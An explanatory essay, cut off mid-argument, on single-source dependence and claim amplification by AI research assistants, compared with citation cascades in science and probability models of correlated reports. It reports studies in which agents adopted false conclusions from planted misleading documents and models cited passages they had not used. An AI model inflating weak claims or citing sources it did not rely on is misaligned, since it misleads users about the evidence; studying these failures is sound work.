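# Single-source dependence and claim amplification by AI research assistants

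## How AI research assistants use sources, and why one source may dominate

An AI research assistant uses a language model to search for documents, read them and write an answer with citations. Some assistants run a single web search and reply in a paragraph. Others, called "deep research agents", search and read over many steps and return a long report. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one. These agents increasingly follow the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an overview of AI tools for research work.

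The citations let a reader check the answer, but they can also unintentionally make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five links after a sentence look like five pieces of evidence, but sometimes they all repeat the same one. Scientists had this problem long before language models. In 2009, the neurologist Steven Greenberg showed how papers citing one another had given a biomedical claim what he called "unfounded authority". AI research assistants might do something similar, faster and for a wider public, by relying on one source or by counting its copies as confirmation.

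### One press release, five news sites

Suppose a company announces in a press release that its scheduling software cuts hospital waiting times by 40%. The figure comes from the company's count at one clinic over one month, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Five news sites run the story. Two reprint the release almost word for word, two shorten it, and one rewrites it and adds a general paragraph about waiting lists. A hospital manager then asks an assistant whether scheduling software reduces waiting times. The assistant says it does, by about 40%, and cites the five news stories, which all rely on the press release.

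A document is any page, paper or article that an assistant can retrieve. The release and the five articles make six documents here. An origin is the observation, dataset, study or first statement from which a claim descends. The only origin here is the count at the clinic. A copy is a document that repeats another's claim, word for word or reworded, without new evidence for it. All five articles are copies, even the one with the extra paragraph, because that paragraph adds nothing new about the 40%. If one of the reporters had obtained waiting times from a second hospital that uses the software, her article would have added a second origin.

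Copying on this scale is ordinary in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that a program for detecting near-identical text linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher. The sample held only about 28% of the archive, so the partners of many copies were missing, and the program cannot detect rewording. In a test, it caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 rewrites by a language model. Of 150 linked pairs sorted by cause, 52 came from news-agency stories, 40 from articles shared within one media group, 22 from licensed syndication and only 8 from press releases. Another 27 were false matches on shared boilerplate. The hospital story therefore spread by one of the less common routes, though all of them turn one origin into many documents.

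### From question to cited answer

*Deep Research*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), divides the research process into planning, developing queries, exploring the web and generating the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, by Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), models an agent with just three actions: searching, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetching, which returns the text of one page; and stopping to write. A source can gain influence at every point in this process, for different reasons.

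During planning, the assistant breaks the user's question into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a product in which the user can edit the proposed plan before the search begins and restrict the search to chosen websites. The user's wording also affects the plan. A manager who has seen one of the five articles may ask why scheduling software cuts waiting times by 40%, and an assistant that bases its plan on that question will look for mechanisms without checking the figure.

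*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested how ten models searched small collections of invented documents, with or without a wrong hypothesis from the user. The wrong hypothesis reduced the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found any counter-evidence by 55.5 percentage points, and reduced its accuracy by 43.5 points. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, neither measure changed by more than two points. GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 found counter-evidence about as often with the hypothesis as without it, but their accuracy still fell by more than 20 points, so the harm occurred after the evidence was found. The collections were very unlike the open web, with only 19 to 29 documents of under twenty words each, but the differences between models suggest that searching does not inevitably produce this effect.

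Next the assistant writes search queries, and it reads the results of earlier ones before writing later ones. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests that outside agents had sent to a public research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had already appeared in text retrieved during the session, though this does not prove that the agents took the words from that text. In the hospital case, the press release might use a newly coined phrase for the method. If the assistant then searches for that phrase, the best matches will be the release and its copies, and an independent evaluation that uses ordinary language will rank lower or not appear.

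The search engine then returns a ranked list, which often repeats pages from earlier searches. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ITER*, examined 26,482 recorded runs of one deep research agent and found that 54.9% of the documents it opened turned up again in a later search. Of those reappearances, 44.3% were in first place. All ten results of the first search are new by definition, but from the eighth search onward only 3.9 in ten were new. This happens because the search engine receives only the latest query and has no record of what the agent has already read, so repeated pages take places that unread ones could have had.

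The effect of the order of search results is less clear. Xiao and Yu put a document supporting the wrong answer either above or below one supporting the right answer on an otherwise identical results page. Putting the wrong one first raised adoption of the wrong answer by between 7.6 and 66 points, depending on the model, with a clear effect in nine of the ten models. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted misleading documents among the results of full deep research systems and found that position had almost no effect. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the documents were at the front of the list and in 64.5% when they were at the back. A plausible reason for the difference is that Xiao and Yu's agents had only three actions in which to search, open pages and decide, whereas a long research run can work down the list.

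A model can hold only so much text at once, so an assistant condenses what it reads. In Anthropic's research feature, subordinate agents each explore part of the question and pass a condensed version of what they find to a lead agent. "The essence of search is compression," Anthropic writes in an account quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog. Much of the text an assistant holds is already condensed before the agents summarize it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that accumulated search snippets, not the pages the agents opened, took up most of their working text. Yu and colleagues list reliance on snippets among the common errors and found it in 20 of 100 runs by GPT-5-mini on a set of hard web-browsing questions. A snippet from one of the five articles might well include the 40% figure but omit "according to the company".

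Condensed notes also obscure where claims came from. In the system described in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents extract evidence from pages, an aggregator merges it into short reports, and a writer works from those reports. Each piece of evidence carries an identifier computed from its page's web address. This is a sensible way to keep citations attached to text, but the five news articles get five different identifiers, and nothing in them connects the articles to one press release. Claims can also persist once they are in the notes. Zhu and colleagues inspected the records of one system and found that misleading evidence from early in the run reappeared during the later writing.

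When the assistant drafts its answer, it has to weigh the evidence in its notes. Yu and colleagues had a language model check 100 reports from each of two open deep research systems for several problems. One was "Contradiction Neglect and Sourcing Bias", which means passing over conflicting evidence and relying on sources that came early or stood out. The model found it in 10 reports from one system and 23 from the other. Because the category combines these two problems, the counts give only a rough idea of how often one source dominates. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared search systems on 11,000 real queries, found that biases in the systems' choice of sources compounded as they wrote their answers.

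Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe models that write the answer first and then cite whichever passage looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven pointed to a source that the model had not used. All five articles look equally close to the sentence about waiting times, so an assistant that took the figure from one of them can cite the other four without any further reading.

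*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public systems as they stood in August 2025, partly measures this. It computed the smallest set of listed sources that would still support every supported statement in an answer, as a share of all the sources listed. The share was 87.5% for OpenAI's deep research with GPT-5 and 33.1% for Gemini's. An answer that cites five copies of a press release for its only claim would get 20%, but so would an answer that cites five separate hospital trials, since any one of them would support the claim. The measure therefore detects redundant citations but doesn't distinguish copies from independent confirmation.

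### Inventing, misreporting and over-relying

Complaints about AI citations often combine faults that have little in common. One such fault is inventing a source. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that 154 of the 200 answers from Grok 3 cited links that led to error pages. These tools are old now, but the fault is easy to recognize because the link doesn't work.

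An assistant can also misreport a real source. The hospital answer would do this if it gave the 40% as an average across many hospitals when the article mentioned only one clinic. *DeepTRACE* found that when GPT-5 used ordinary web search, the cited page supported the sentence citing it for only 31.4% of citations. The manager can catch this error too, but she has to read the page.

Neither check detects over-reliance on a real source. Every link in the hospital answer works, and every article contains the 40% figure. The answer still has a single-source dependence, meaning roughly that its conclusion would lose its support if the clinic's count turned out to be wrong, however many documents it cites. To find this out, the manager would have to compare the articles and look for what they have in common.

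Links may not help a reader count the origins of a claim, because assistants sometimes cite a copy instead of the original article. In the Tow Center's test, Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three queries out of ten, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. CJR also describes an earlier test in which ChatGPT linked to a plagiarized version of a *New York Times* article. Citing a copy affects the publisher's credit and traffic, and it also removes the reader's most direct clue to where the claim originated.

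### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that AI research assistants can give a weak claim authority it has not earned runs as follows.

1. Assistants draw on concentrated sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) collected 2,848 answers from four AI search engines and measured how unevenly their citations fell across websites, on a scale where 0 means a perfectly even spread and 1 means total concentration. The result was 0.68. On the other side, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that AI search consults a broader set of sources than the top results of an ordinary search engine.

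2. One document can decide an answer. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, no report adopted the false conclusion when the misleading documents were absent. With a single one present, 54.7% did.

3. Models count copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed language models invented claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the false ones on one report and 90% on three identical reprints. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rise was from 64% to 76%, too small to be statistically significant.

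4. AI answers re-enter the record. People publish text that assistants wrote, and assistants can later retrieve it. If the manager puts the 40% in a blog post, there is a seventh document with the same origin.

5. Many people consult the same assistants. A thousand managers searching separately would read different things, and some of them might come across a hospital where the software did not help. A thousand managers with the same assistant may all get the same five links. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that different AI engines relied on "concentrated, shared sources" for little-known subjects, whereas *Answer Bubbles* found that systems diverged sharply in what they cited.

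A claim with weak evidence can therefore come to look well supported, first in one answer and then more widely, without any new evidence.

Some of the five premises matter more to the argument than others. If one document is usually enough to settle an answer, copies have little left to change in the model's answer and mainly lengthen the list of citations the reader sees. Zhu and colleagues' results are some evidence for this, since going from one misleading document to three raised the average adoption rate only from 54.7% to 61.0%. If models instead tend to reject a claim made by one document but accept it from several, as phi4 did, then copying causes most of the harm, and an assistant that could recognize copies would avoid much of it. Reuse and shared assistants then determine how far an overrated claim spreads and how hard it is to correct, but they would matter much less if assistants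 weighed their sources well.

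## Citation cascades in science

The five news articles in the hospital example all repeated one clinic's figure. Scientific papers can do the same for decades, with a proper citation at every step. In a citation cascade, each publication accepts a claim because earlier ones did, so citations accumulate without new evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps what looks like a citation cascade by collecting the published statements of a single medical claim and tracing the citations behind them.

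### One claim in 242 papers

The claim concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called β amyloid accumulates in the brain and injures it. Many researchers believed that the muscle fibers of myositis patients also produce β amyloid, and that it injures the fibers. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and researchers were basing research and treatment trials on it.

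Greenberg searched PubMed for English-language papers that might connect muscle disease with β amyloid or the molecules it comes from. The search returned 766 papers, of which 242 discussed the claim. He copied out each statement of the claim, listed the papers cited there, and graded every citation as supportive, neutral or critical. He also sorted the papers into those reporting experimental data on the claim, reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and others. A colleague checked the extraction for 17% of the papers, including all those with data on the claim. The resulting network has papers as points and 675 citations as links. It leaves out citations made for other purposes, so it shows only how authors backed up this claim.

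Four papers with experimental data supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Greenberg also faults the papers for not counting the affected fibers and for using reagents that could not properly distinguish β amyloid from its precursor protein.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibers. Two others, from the laboratory behind the supportive papers, reported that the precursor protein and its RNA transcript also appeared in regenerating muscle in every other disease examined, which suggests that neither is specific to this disease.

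Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations and the six critical ones 6%, or roughly 50 citations per supportive paper and two per critical paper. Authors left out the critical data even though nobody had refuted them, and some omitted critical data they had produced themselves. One team reported in a critical paper that immune cells invading the muscle make β amyloid in all inflammatory muscle diseases. The team never cited that finding again, though it cited other data papers on the subject 104 times.

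The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg requested 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded and received nine. Eight contained biased citation or claims supported only by citation. Some applicants used these claims to justify their proposed experiments, so the belief also influenced what evidence researchers would collect next.

### Greenberg's vocabulary

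Citation bias is the systematic ignoring of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. Greenberg tested for it in the network by checking whether the number of citations that the data papers received differed by a statistically significant amount.

He defines amplification as the expansion of a belief system without data. It occurs when authors support a claim by citing papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. More broadly, amplification is any growth in the apparent support for a claim without new evidence, which also covers the five news articles. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, and supportive citation paths (chains of citations linking one paper to another) grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. One review article was on 63% of all paths in the network, and four reviews by a single research group together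 covered 95%.

Invention covers several ways that citing can produce an apparent fact, whether deliberately or through negligence. One of these is citation diversion, which means citing a paper's content but giving it a different meaning. For example, one data paper found no β amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two, but three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim.

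Citation transmutation occurs when a hypothesis comes to be presented as fact through citation alone. An early paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. No experiment done between the two papers had established that order.

A dead end citation cites a paper in support of a claim that the paper doesn't address. Nine of the 37 citations supporting the idea that β amyloid comes first were dead ends. Greenberg also describes back door invention, in which authors repeatedly pass off abstracts as peer-reviewed papers, and title invention, in which a paper's title reports experimental results that the paper doesn't contain.

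An AI assistant that reads this literature could inherit its bias even if it makes no mistakes of its own. Greenberg calculated each paper's "authority" from the citations among the papers, as many web search engines do with links between pages. The ten most authoritative papers all endorsed the claim, but only four had data on it. A search engine that ranked the papers this way would return those ten first.

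### What a path count measures

The 777-fold growth in the study needs careful interpretation. Suppose a network has one data paper, two reviews (A and B) and three later papers. If review A cites the data paper, review B cites both the data paper and review A, and each later paper cites both reviews, there are nine citations in total.

One path starts at review A and leads to the data paper. Three start at review B: one directly to the data paper, one to review A, and one through review A to the data paper. Six start at each of the three later papers, because a path can stop at either review or continue along any of the four paths that start at the reviews. The total is 1 + 3 + 18 = 22 paths. The table compares this with two other ways the same six papers could cite one another.

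| Who cites whom | Citations | Paths | Papers with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two reviews and three later papers cite only the data paper | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The later papers cite both reviews, as described above | 9 | 22 | 1 |
| The later papers also cite every later paper that came before them | 12 | 50 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, the number of citations grows 2.4-fold and the number of paths grows tenfold, while the evidence stays the same. This is amplification in Greenberg's sense. He points out that authors could avoid it by citing only primary data for a claim, as in the first row.

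The table also supports a criticism of his path counts. If every new paper cites all the earlier ones, the number of paths that begin at the newest paper roughly doubles with each new paper. A well-supported claim in a busy field would show the same growth. So the 777-fold growth doesn't show that belief in the claim, or anyone's influence over it, grew 777-fold.

A review's share of the paths can mislead in the same way. In the 22-path network, review A lies on 15 paths, or 68%, but if it had never existed, every later paper would still reach the data paper through review B. In Greenberg's network, the leading review lay on 63% of the paths, compared with only about 2% for a randomly chosen paper. That shows the paths were unusually concentrated on one review, but not how many authors it persuaded. The path count also doesn't show how many authors the three diverted citations persuaded.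 Those citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths over ten years, but one of them was in a review that became one of the four most heavily used, so that single misreading was bound to lie on thousands of paths.

None of this affects the citation bias, because the 94% and 6% are counts of direct citations, and the contents of the ten data papers don't depend on how anyone counts paths.

It may be more useful to ask where citation trails end than how many there are. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* built networks of this kind for two beliefs about irrigation, one about food and one about water. The water network alone had 2,926 documents. The researchers looked for the documents where citation trails stopped, and identified those that stated the figure without citing anything and those that did not contain it. In the toy network, every trail stops at the one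 data paper.

Greenberg says he did not test whether the claim about β amyloid was true, so the four supportive papers might be right and the six critical ones wrong. He ran a simulation in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical evidence then available, and five of the six critical papers gained authority. He concludes that without citation bias the field would have been evenly divided. The simulation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it calculates authority from citations and adds citations to the critical papers. It shows that the one-sided authority depended on one-sided citing, but not what researchers would have believed after reading all ten papers.

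### How a cascade starts

Two economics papers from 1992 showed that people can produce a similar result even when they are careful and have nothing to gain from conformity.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. They start out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person whose tip favors A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's tip cancels out the first person's, so she relies on the 51% and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All 100 end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

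*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which it is optimal for a person to follow those ahead regardless of his own information. Its simplest model fits researchers well enough. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false, and is in fact false. Each has done a private experiment that gives the right answer 65% of the time. They can see earlier researchers' decisions but not their experiments.

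The first researcher follows her own experiment, so she accepts the false claim with 35% probability. If she accepts, the second researcher can infer that her experiment supported the claim. He accepts too if his own experiment agrees. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both accept, the third researcher knows that the first experiment supported the claim and that the second probably did. Together these results outweigh her own, so she accepts the claim even if her experiment contradicts it. Everyone after her reasons the same way.

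The chance that the first two researchers both accept is 0.35 × (0.35 + 0.65 × ½), or about 24%, and the chance that they both reject is about 54%. In the remaining 23% of cases they disagree, their decisions cancel out, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first. A cascade therefore forms eventually, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.536), or about 31%. If *p* is the reliability of each experiment, the general formula is (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

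A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 35% of the time, and watching any number of predecessors would lower that by only about four percentage points. If 101 researchers could pool their experimental results, which their decisions don't fully reveal, and go with the majority, they would be wrong only about once in a thousand times.

This is also where the model fits science least well, because researchers publish their data as well as their conclusions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the model with a version in which people can see one another's private information and the group eventually settles on the right answer. The six critical papers on muscle disease were in print, so a cascade could form despite them only if authors relied on other papers' conclusions without looking at the data, or didn't know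 the data existed. Greenberg thinks many didn't know, since none of the review articles mentioned the critical findings. For those authors, citation bias had in effect made the published data private, as the model assumes.

### Why exposure may not end one

In theory, information cascades are easy to break, because even a cascade of a million people contains only the information of the two whose decisions started it. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single public announcement can break a cascade even if it is slightly less informative than one person's private signal. In the example, suppose someone publishes a weak result against the claim after the first two researchers have accepted it. The next researcher whose own experiment also goes against the claim will now reject it. Decisions then depend on experiments again, so later researchers can learn from those decisions.

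Even rare public announcements make a correct cascade more likely. If private signals are right 75% of the time and there are no announcements, the 1,000th person in line is in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. This rises to 0.86 with an average of one announcement per thousand people, and to 0.98 with an average of ten.

That argument assumes that everyone sees the announcement and understands it. In science the announcement is usually another paper, which authors can overlook or misread. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behavior when they know they are being observed. Of these articles, 468 affirmed the effect, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the affirming articles, 404 cited the critique as if it supported the effect,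 which is citation diversion. A critique can therefore add to the citations behind the claim it disputes.

Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that these numbers are limited because a researcher who is convinced by a critique will probably stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect, and so will never be counted. The critiques may have persuaded most researchers. But newcomers and AI assistants learn about the effect from published articles, and most of those affirm it.

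Greenberg suggests other reasons why a scientific cascade may survive exposure. A positive finding leads to more experiments and papers, while a failure to find an effect often leaves little to write about. Funding agencies also want a strong hypothesis based on the current literature, which encourages applicants to build on the accepted view. Researchers who win grants that way then have a reason to interpret their results in favor of that view. The economic models deliberately leave out such pressures.

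### The opioid letter and the spinach legend

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter on narcotic addiction in hospital patients. According to the figures reproduced in Angry Bear's *The Risk of Opioid Addiction*, the letter drew on the records of 39,946 patients. Of these, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction were found among patients with no history of it. The letter concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history.

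In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues analyzed, in the same journal, how later authors had used the letter. They found 608 citations up to March 30 of that year, according to Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017). Most of the citing authors used it as evidence that addiction was rare, CBS News reported, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*. That omission changed the meaning, because doctors were by then prescribing opioids to people at home for chronic conditions such as bad backs and arthritis. A 1998 paper cited the letter to support the statement that one group of pain patients was "literally at no risk for addiction". Citations rose considerably after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995, according to the Washington Times (2017).

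WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that Leung and colleagues believe this pattern of citation contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. This is plausible, but the citation count can't establish it, because drug marketing could have raised both prescriptions and citations. The count does show that authors applied a finding about hospital patients to people the correspondents had never studied.

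Unlike the letter, the claim that the anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal traced in his 2014 paper *Academic Urban Legends* had no data behind it. A 1995 article by K. Sune Larsson said that many people believe spinach is an excellent source of iron because a misplaced decimal point had made its iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article by T. J. Hamblin. Rekdal found that Hamblin's article gave no reference for the story, and no name or date that would help anyone check it. Larsson had also made several errors in repeating it. Rekdal retold the case in the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016).

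Rekdal describes how an author could make the spinach story look solid without doing anything unusual. Many recent journal articles and books repeat it, and a footnote could list several with impressive titles, but all would lead back to one sentence by Hamblin. Other authors had stopped giving any reference, as if the decimal point error were common knowledge. Spinach is not an especially good source of iron, so the conclusion people drew from the story was roughly correct even though the story was undocumented.

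Hamblin was not the first to tell the story. A writer at McGill University recalls reading that the nutritionist Arnold Bender blamed a misplaced decimal point. The writer saw no need to check, especially as Hamblin's article "apparently confirmed the story". But Hamblin offered no evidence, so one unsupported statement was taken as confirmation of another. The story may have started with a real mistake. *The wrong old narrative* reports finding a decimal error in a 1939 paper in *Science*, though it concerned dried peas and beans, and suggests that Bender misremembered it.

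A reader could have detected either problem by opening one short document, but the two cases require different checks. In the opioid case, the original source exists, and the reader must compare its patients with those in the claim. In the spinach case, a link checker would find that Hamblin's article exists and contains the story, but only a reader who looked for Hamblin's evidence for it would notice that it was missing.

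Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) describe a case similar to the spinach story in *Scientific telephone*. They traced an estimate of the share of the Earth's land covered by lichens to a 1987 publication that gave no evidence for it and had not been peer reviewed. They found 76 academic articles citing the estimate, some of which changed the number or its context. Other papers had cited those articles 4,125 times in total.

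*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) used a computer model to compare 13 million pairs of sentences, one from a citing paper and one from the paper it cited. When an intermediate paper misreported the original claim, later papers that cited both were less faithful to the original. Listing the original as a reference evidently doesn't guarantee that later papers will correct the error.

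### How common citation bias is

Case studies can't show how often any of this happens, since researchers choose them because something looks wrong. Studies of citation bias across whole fields give a better idea, and the typical effect is much smaller than in Greenberg's network. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* examined research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, and found that positive studies were about 1.5 times as likely as negative ones to be cited. It also describes a systematic review and meta-analysis of several fields, most of them biomedical, that found about the same figure for statistically significant results.

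If a field had equal numbers of positive and negative studies, a ratio of 1.5 would give the positive ones about 60% of the citations, and a reader who followed the references would still find the negative ones fairly often. In Greenberg's network, the average supportive paper received more than 20 times as many citations as the average critical one, so a reader could easily have missed the critical papers. The two ratios are calculated differently, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by the difference in method.

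For the clot-dissolving stroke drug tPA, *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* found that authors cited trials showing a benefit more than three times as often as neutral trials and nearly ten times as often as negative ones. There were only eight major tPA trials, so one famous trial could account for much of the difference. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. One article questioning the surgery received only two citations, while supporters of the surgery cited one another heavily.

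Better research does not necessarily attract more citations. *Don't Let the Truth Get in the Way of a Good Story* found that, in a small group of studies on job strain and heart disease, those reporting higher risks received more citations, but those of higher quality did not. The bisphenol A study and the meta-analysis both found that authors' conclusions affected citations more than the statistical significance of their data did. One would expect this if many people cite a paper after reading little more than its conclusion.

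The prevalence of full cascades is harder to judge, because citation bias alone doesn't produce one. Authors must also accept the claim because earlier papers made it, and the contrary evidence must go unseen. Letrud and Hernes note that researchers have firmly identified only a limited number of scientific myths, but suspect that such myths are not marginal.

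## When a further source adds support

The four papers that supported the β amyloid claim all came from one laboratory. Together they provide more support than one paper, but presumably less than four papers from four laboratories. How much less depends on what could have made all four of the laboratory's papers wrong at once.

### The removal test

Testing a conclusion for single-source dependence means listing the origins behind it and removing each in turn, along with every document that descends from it, with the others left in place. If the remaining evidence no longer justifies the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the removed origin.

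The test is to remove an origin along with every document that relies on it. All five news articles in the assistant's answer rely on the clinic's count, so if the hospital manager removes the count, none of them can support the answer. If she removed only one article, four would remain and the answer would still look robust.

The dependence is visible when an answer cites a single document, and hidden when it cites many documents with one origin.

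The result of the test can depend on how the conclusion is worded. Suppose the answer also cites a trial at another hospital, where the software cut waiting times by 10%. Without the clinic's count, the trial still gives some support to the claim that the software reduces waiting times, but none to the claim that it reduces them by about 40%. A long report therefore needs a separate test for each claim.

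Counting a claim's origins doesn't show whether each one supports it independently. For example, an estimate of a hospital's cost per patient might combine a budget from the finance ministry with a patient count from the health ministry. The estimate fails if either figure is wrong, so it depends on both sources.

### Three reports that agree

Probability theory can be used to calculate how much a further report should raise confidence in a claim. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates this exactly for reports that are each right 65% of the time. Suppose the claim is as likely to be true as false before any report arrives.

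The first report in favor of the claim multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, which makes the claim 65% likely. If a second report agrees and is independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.86 again and the probability rises to 78%. A third independent report that agrees raises it to 86%.

This multiplication requires conditional independence, which means that, given whether the claim is true, knowing that one source is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. Sources that meet this condition can still agree often, so frequent agreement doesn't prove copying. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right.

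Three copies of the original leave confidence in its claim at 65%, because each copy would match it whether the claim was true or false.

Many real cases lie in between. Suppose three reporters each phone the same clinic manager to ask whether waiting times fell. The manager may be mistaken, and each reporter may also misunderstand her. Shao and colleagues model this by keeping each report right 65% of the time overall while varying how strongly the reports' accuracy is correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, the manager is right about 75% of the time, and each reporter reports the opposite of what she said about 20% of the time. If all three report that waiting times fell, she almost certainly told them so, but she could still be wrong, so confidence that they fell should be 74%. At a correlation of 0.6, the manager is right only 69% of the time and the reporters make fewer mistakes, so confidence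 after three matching reports should be 69%.

The table shows these results as weights. A weight of 1.70 means the three reports together should move the odds as much as 1.70 independent reports would. The last column gives the result of a general formula, explained below.

| Correlation between the reports' being right | Confidence after three agree | Exact weight | Weight by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
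| 0 (independent) | 0.86 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |

Each additional report adds much less support than the one before. At a correlation of 0.3, the second reporter adds 0.53 of an independent report and the third adds 0.18. At 0.6, they add 0.24 and 0.03. Confidence can't rise above the manager's own accuracy, however many reporters call, because at best their reports establish exactly what she said.

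These figures also show that the removal test needs a threshold. With three independent reports, removing one lowers confidence from 86% to 78%. Someone who needs 80% confidence to act therefore depends on each report, but someone who needs only 75% could lose any one of them and still act.

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share an origin as independent. A common remedy is to count each source once, but this can be less accurate than counting every report. Shao and colleagues compared several counting rules on cases with two sources and three reports from each, measuring error as the average squared distance between a rule's answer and the correct probability. At a correlation of 0.3, keeping only the first report from each source gave an error of 0.024, while counting all six reports as independent gave 0.009. At 0.6, keeping only the first report was more accurate, with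 an error of 0.012 compared with 0.021 for all six.

A third rule took the majority view among each source's three reports and counted it as one report. Its errors were only 0.005 and 0.001. Most of the error from keeping only the first report therefore came from discarding the other two, which could have exposed a mistake in the first. These errors come from applying the rules exactly, and a language model told to follow one may not do so.

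### What correlated sources are worth

If *k* sources give numerical estimates of the same quantity, their errors are normally distributed with the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the sources together provide as much information as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones.

Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. If each estimate's error has variance *v*, the average of *k* estimates has variance *v*/*k* when the errors are independent, and *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]/*k* when each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of *k* correlated estimates is therefore as precise as the average of *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent ones.

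With a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth 1.67 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. The total can never reach 2 because the formula's limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits any number of sources to the value of ten independent ones.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives a case in which the formula is exact. Several reports describe one piece of evidence, which has its own error, and each report adds a separate error in reading it. Here ρ is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the evidence. Adding reports averages out the reading errors but does not reduce the error in the evidence.

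Real collections of documents often violate the assumptions. For example, five copies of a press release and one independent evaluation are not all equally correlated, so a single ρ cannot describe them. One can instead apply the formula to each group of related documents and add the results, as Bara does. The five copies then count as one source and the evaluation as another, for a total of two.

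The formula also overstates the value of the yes-or-no reports in the table, and by more as reports accumulate. At a correlation of 0.3, its limit is 3.33 independent reports, but any number of calls to the clinic manager would be worth at most about 1.77. Hardly anyone knows the correlation between two news sites' errors, so the formula is probably most useful as a warning that many related sources can be worth little more than a few.

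### Whether a follower adds anything

Philosophers have debated the same problem about experts. Suppose a layperson finds that two experts disagree and most other experts side with one of them. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether she should go with the majority. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman's argument has four premises.

1. Someone's belief is evidence for a claim only if that person is more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false.
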